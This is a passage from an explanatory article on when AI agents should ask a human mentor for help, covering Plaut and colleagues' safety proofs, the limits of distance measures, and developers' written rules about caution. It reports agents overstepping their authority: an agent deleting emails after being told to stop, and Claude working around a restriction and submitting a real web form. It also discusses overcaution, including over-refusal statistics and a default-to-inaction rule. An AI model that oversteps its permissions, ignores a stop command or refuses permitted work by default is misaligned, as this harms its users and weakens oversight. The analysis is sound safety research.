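Here $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, and $\lVert x-x'\rVert$ is the distance between two situations. In words, the action the mentor would take in a similar situation is almost as safe in this one as the action the mentor would take here. If $L$ is 0.1 per millimetre, applying a doctor's decision for a 3 mm spot on a scan to a 3.1 mm spot is at most one percentage point less safe than applying their decision for a 3.1 mm spot.

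### Keep asking or fail

This assumption is not enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the share of steps on which an agent asks the mentor approaches zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent would almost certainly cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid. This holds even if the situations arrive at random and the agent knows all of them in advance.

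The proof represents situations as numbers between 0 and 1 and divides that range into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, which is highest in the middle of the section and falls to zero at its edges. A separate coin flip decides which action is safe in each section, so an answer about one section doesn't help identify the safe action in another.

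Suppose there are a million sections and 100 million steps, $L$ is 1, and the agent asks 100,000 questions. It asks nothing in at least 900,000 sections, so it has to guess there, and it is wrong on about 45 million steps. Each wrong guess has at most a one in two million chance of causing catastrophe, and on average half that, but together they leave the agent only about a one in 77,000 chance of avoiding it. The number of sections has to be chosen carefully, because with as many sections as steps, each risk would be so small that even an agent that was always wrong would avoid catastrophe about 78% of the time.

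The mentor in this proof follows a million unrelated rules. Real experts are presumably more regular, and the positive result depends on that.

### When the mentor is learnable

Plaut and colleagues next assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the set's VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the set includes a policy matching every possible assignment of two actions. Rules of the form "operate if the spot is larger than some size" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule operates on a small spot and leaves a larger one alone. If only the VC dimension is finite, the proof also requires that situations not be too concentrated in any small region. This requirement is unnecessary if the set's Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure, is finite.

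The algorithm keeps a list of candidate policies and lowers the weight of any that disagree with the mentor. At most steps it draws a policy according to these weights and proposes that policy's action. It asks the mentor at random with a small probability, so that it keeps learning. It also asks whenever the mentor did not choose the proposed action in any nearby stored situation. The algorithm therefore asks about an unfamiliar action even in a familiar situation, much as a support constraint would exclude that action.

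The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance rule limits how bad each one can be. Ignoring constants and logarithms, if each situation is described by a single number and $L=1$, the agent makes about 100 mistakes in a million steps. Each adds at most 0.01% to the risk, so the total is about 1%. To keep the risk this low, the agent asks about 100,000 questions, or one every ten steps.

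In general, with $n$ numbers describing a situation, the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than roughly

$$T^{-1/(2n+1)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$$

As the designers wanted, the regret and the share of questions (the second quantity divided by $T$) both approach zero. But with $n=10$, the bound on the share of questions does not fall to 10% until $10^{42}$ steps. An agent could ask less often than the bound allows, but an assistant's situation surely takes far more than ten numbers to describe. The paper also allows for a list of up to about $10^{56}$ candidate policies, given a VC dimension of 10 and the precision used in the million-step example.

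The theorem guarantees only that the agent will be about as safe as its mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor can satisfy it while being reckless too. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to use AI there.

### Actions that change what comes next

In the 2024 model, the researchers compare the agent and the mentor on the same series of situations. But an agent that makes a mistake may enter situations that the mentor would never have faced. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to this case, in which the agent also has to earn reward and is never reset.

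Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call Heaven or Hell. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which, so it can't safely ignore either action or try either one. Under a guarantee like Cohen and Hutter's, which evaluates the agent only from its current situation, an agent in Hell would count as a success. Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor in the same state, let each follow its own path, and compare their total rewards.

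Under the same kinds of assumption as before, the average shortfall per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both approach zero. The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm when its proposed action has a close precedent, and asks when it doesn't. The proof uses the fact that the agent never sees the payoffs. Since the payoffs can't influence what it does, its behaviour has to be safe for every pattern of danger that satisfies local generalisation. One such pattern can represent the chance of drifting away from the states that the mentor would have reached, so an agent that is safe against all of them also earns nearly the mentor's reward. Safety in only one environment would not guarantee this, since an agent can often avoid disaster by achieving nothing.

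The new bound on questions is better but still far from practical. With ten numbers per situation, the share falls to 10% after about $10^{22}$ steps, again ignoring constants. The agent also starts with no knowledge. Plaut and colleagues suggest that future work could start it with a record of past decisions, which would bring the method closer to offline reinforcement learning.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will outperform its mentor. The paper cites a 2019 result by Kosoy in which an agent can eventually do so, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. That result assumes a finite number of states and of hypotheses about the world.

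### Knowing when to ask, and whom

Both proofs assume the agent can reliably measure how far a situation is from the ones it has asked about. The agent doesn't need to know how to describe situations well, but the distances have to reflect danger. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard. If the risk of cancer jumped for spots larger than 3 mm, a measure based only on size would put spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm close together when they should be far apart.

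Language makes the problem worse. The commands to delete a folder called "test" and one called "production" differ by a single word. If the agent treats that difference as small, it deletes "production" without asking because the mentor once approved deleting "test". If it treats every difference in wording as large, it asks constantly, as would the pessimistic imitator described earlier. Some kind of distance condition is still unavoidable. Plaut and colleagues show that if any departure from the mentor's action is fatal, no algorithm can avoid catastrophe while asking only rarely, even when the mentor's policies are learnable.

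The mentor's policy also has to stay fixed. If a routine software update turns out to contain a backdoor, a competent mentor will change their advice, but an agent that relies on the earlier answer has no reason to ask again. Asking also doesn't help if the mentor is as puzzled as the agent.

Finally, the proofs count questions but not the time spent waiting for answers. They assume the mentor acts at once, in time to prevent harm. In the server example, that would reduce the loss from asking to 3 however urgent the problem was, and the worst-case planner would never need to move the files on its own. An assistant that works overnight while its user sleeps would have to wait for an answer, which is closer to the situation in the table.

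### When language agents press on

Current agents often fail to stop even when stopping would do little harm. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes thousands of test runs, reported in October 2026 by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University, in which AI agents exceeded the authority their users had given them 19.2% of the time. If that rate applied independently to 20 tasks, an agent would have about a 1.4% chance of getting through all of them without overstepping. The rate in ordinary work could be much lower or higher, depending on how often tasks give the agent a reason to overstep.

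The same article describes a February 2026 case in which Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the instruction to wait for approval was apparently lost when the agent compressed its history to fit its working memory. The agent began deleting emails and continued after she told it to stop.

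This agent had an obvious fallback, waiting, and an available mentor who knew the answer. But it did not treat its situation as unfamiliar, even though the inbox was too large for its memory. Better estimates of each email's value would not have helped. A limit outside the model, such as an email account that blocks deletions until the user confirms them, would have worked even after the instruction was lost.

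*Governance earns its keep when it stops a successful-looking task* (Neely, 2026) reports that Anthropic found similar behaviour in its own tests. When its model Claude could not finish a task as given, it sometimes worked around a restriction instead of stopping, and once it submitted a form on a real website. Anthropic said the effects were minimal, but turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could show that its monitoring worked. Neely, a consultant, accepts that a hard stop at the wrong moment can also do damage, and he suggests planning the recovery in advance so that stopping does less harm.

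### When caution gets in the way

An agent that never did anything would get a perfect score on a test that counts only oversteps. Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and it refuses 95% of the harmful ones and 5% of the others. It refuses 95 harmful requests and 4,995 safe ones, so about 98% of its refusals are mistakes. The policy is worth having only if answering a harmful request is more than about 53 times as bad as refusing a safe one. That may well be true of instructions for a weapon but not of a rude joke, so a single refusal rate can't show whether an assistant is too cautious.

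Asking often causes a similar problem. An agent that asks on 5% of the steps in a 200-step task interrupts its user ten times. The user may start approving requests without reading them, and would then no longer resemble the mentor the theorems assume.

One way to limit this is to include the cost of help when training an agent to decide whether to seek it. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a stronger model in place of a human mentor. A small language model reasons through a question, and a larger one evaluates that reasoning and gives its own answer. A separate policy then accepts one of the two answers or starts another round, up to a maximum of four. On two question-answering benchmarks, the trained policy cost up to 30% less than other cost-aware methods at the same target reliability.

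The guarantee behind that target applies only to questions that some sequence of choices would answer correctly. It doesn't help when neither model can find the answer, just as the mentor theorems don't help when the mentor doesn't know what to do. A wrong answer on these benchmarks also does no lasting damage, so the experiment provides little evidence about when an agent should ask before deleting something.

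### Written rules about caution

Developers also write down how they want their models to act when unsure. In the April edition of its *Model Spec*, the public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told models to default to inaction when two of the spec's highest-level principles conflict. This rule amounts to choosing the bottom option in the server example without looking up its cost. In the October edition, OpenAI (2025) also told models to ask clarifying questions when their actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to limit errors by controlling side effects.

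OpenAI revised its Model Spec again in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Under the new edition, models should account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions and be truthful about their uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

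Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the new text with the old. If people might not endorse their own request on reflection, the model should check with them, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative where needed. But it should not treat its guess about what they would decide as their actual decision. It must also treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. That rule would cover a model that submits a form on a real website during an evaluation.

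The protection is weaker now that the rule on controlling side effects has moved from root level to user level, where users can override it. A user who knows that a server holds nothing important can tell the agent not to worry about it, but a user could also give that instruction by mistake. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though when he consulted an AI model, its answer was that the change made no practical difference.

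Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies less on rules of this kind. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. The constitution keeps a few firm prohibitions for especially high-stakes cases, which Claude can always obey by refusing. But it adds that refusing is not automatically safe in other respects, so it treats inaction as having downsides. It also says that pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. When aims conflict, Claude should generally prioritize not undermining human oversight, because its own values or beliefs may be mistaken.

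Both documents therefore favour asking over guessing when an action is hard to undo. Neither gives a number for how unfamiliar a situation must be, or how much delay is acceptable, before the model should ask. An uncertainty penalty must include such numbers, although they may be wrong.

A written rule also affects a model only through training or through text the model reads while it works. OpenAI has said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). Training can easily work against the rule. Suppose an exercise gives 1 point for a finished task and none if the assistant stops to ask what the user wants. Guessing succeeds 90% of the time. A grader deducts points when the assistant guesses but should have asked, and catches only one in ten of these breaches. Training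 then favours asking only if the deduction exceeds 9 points. If the exercise instead continued after the question, and the user's answer always led to success, asking would earn the full point and training would favour it even without a deduction.
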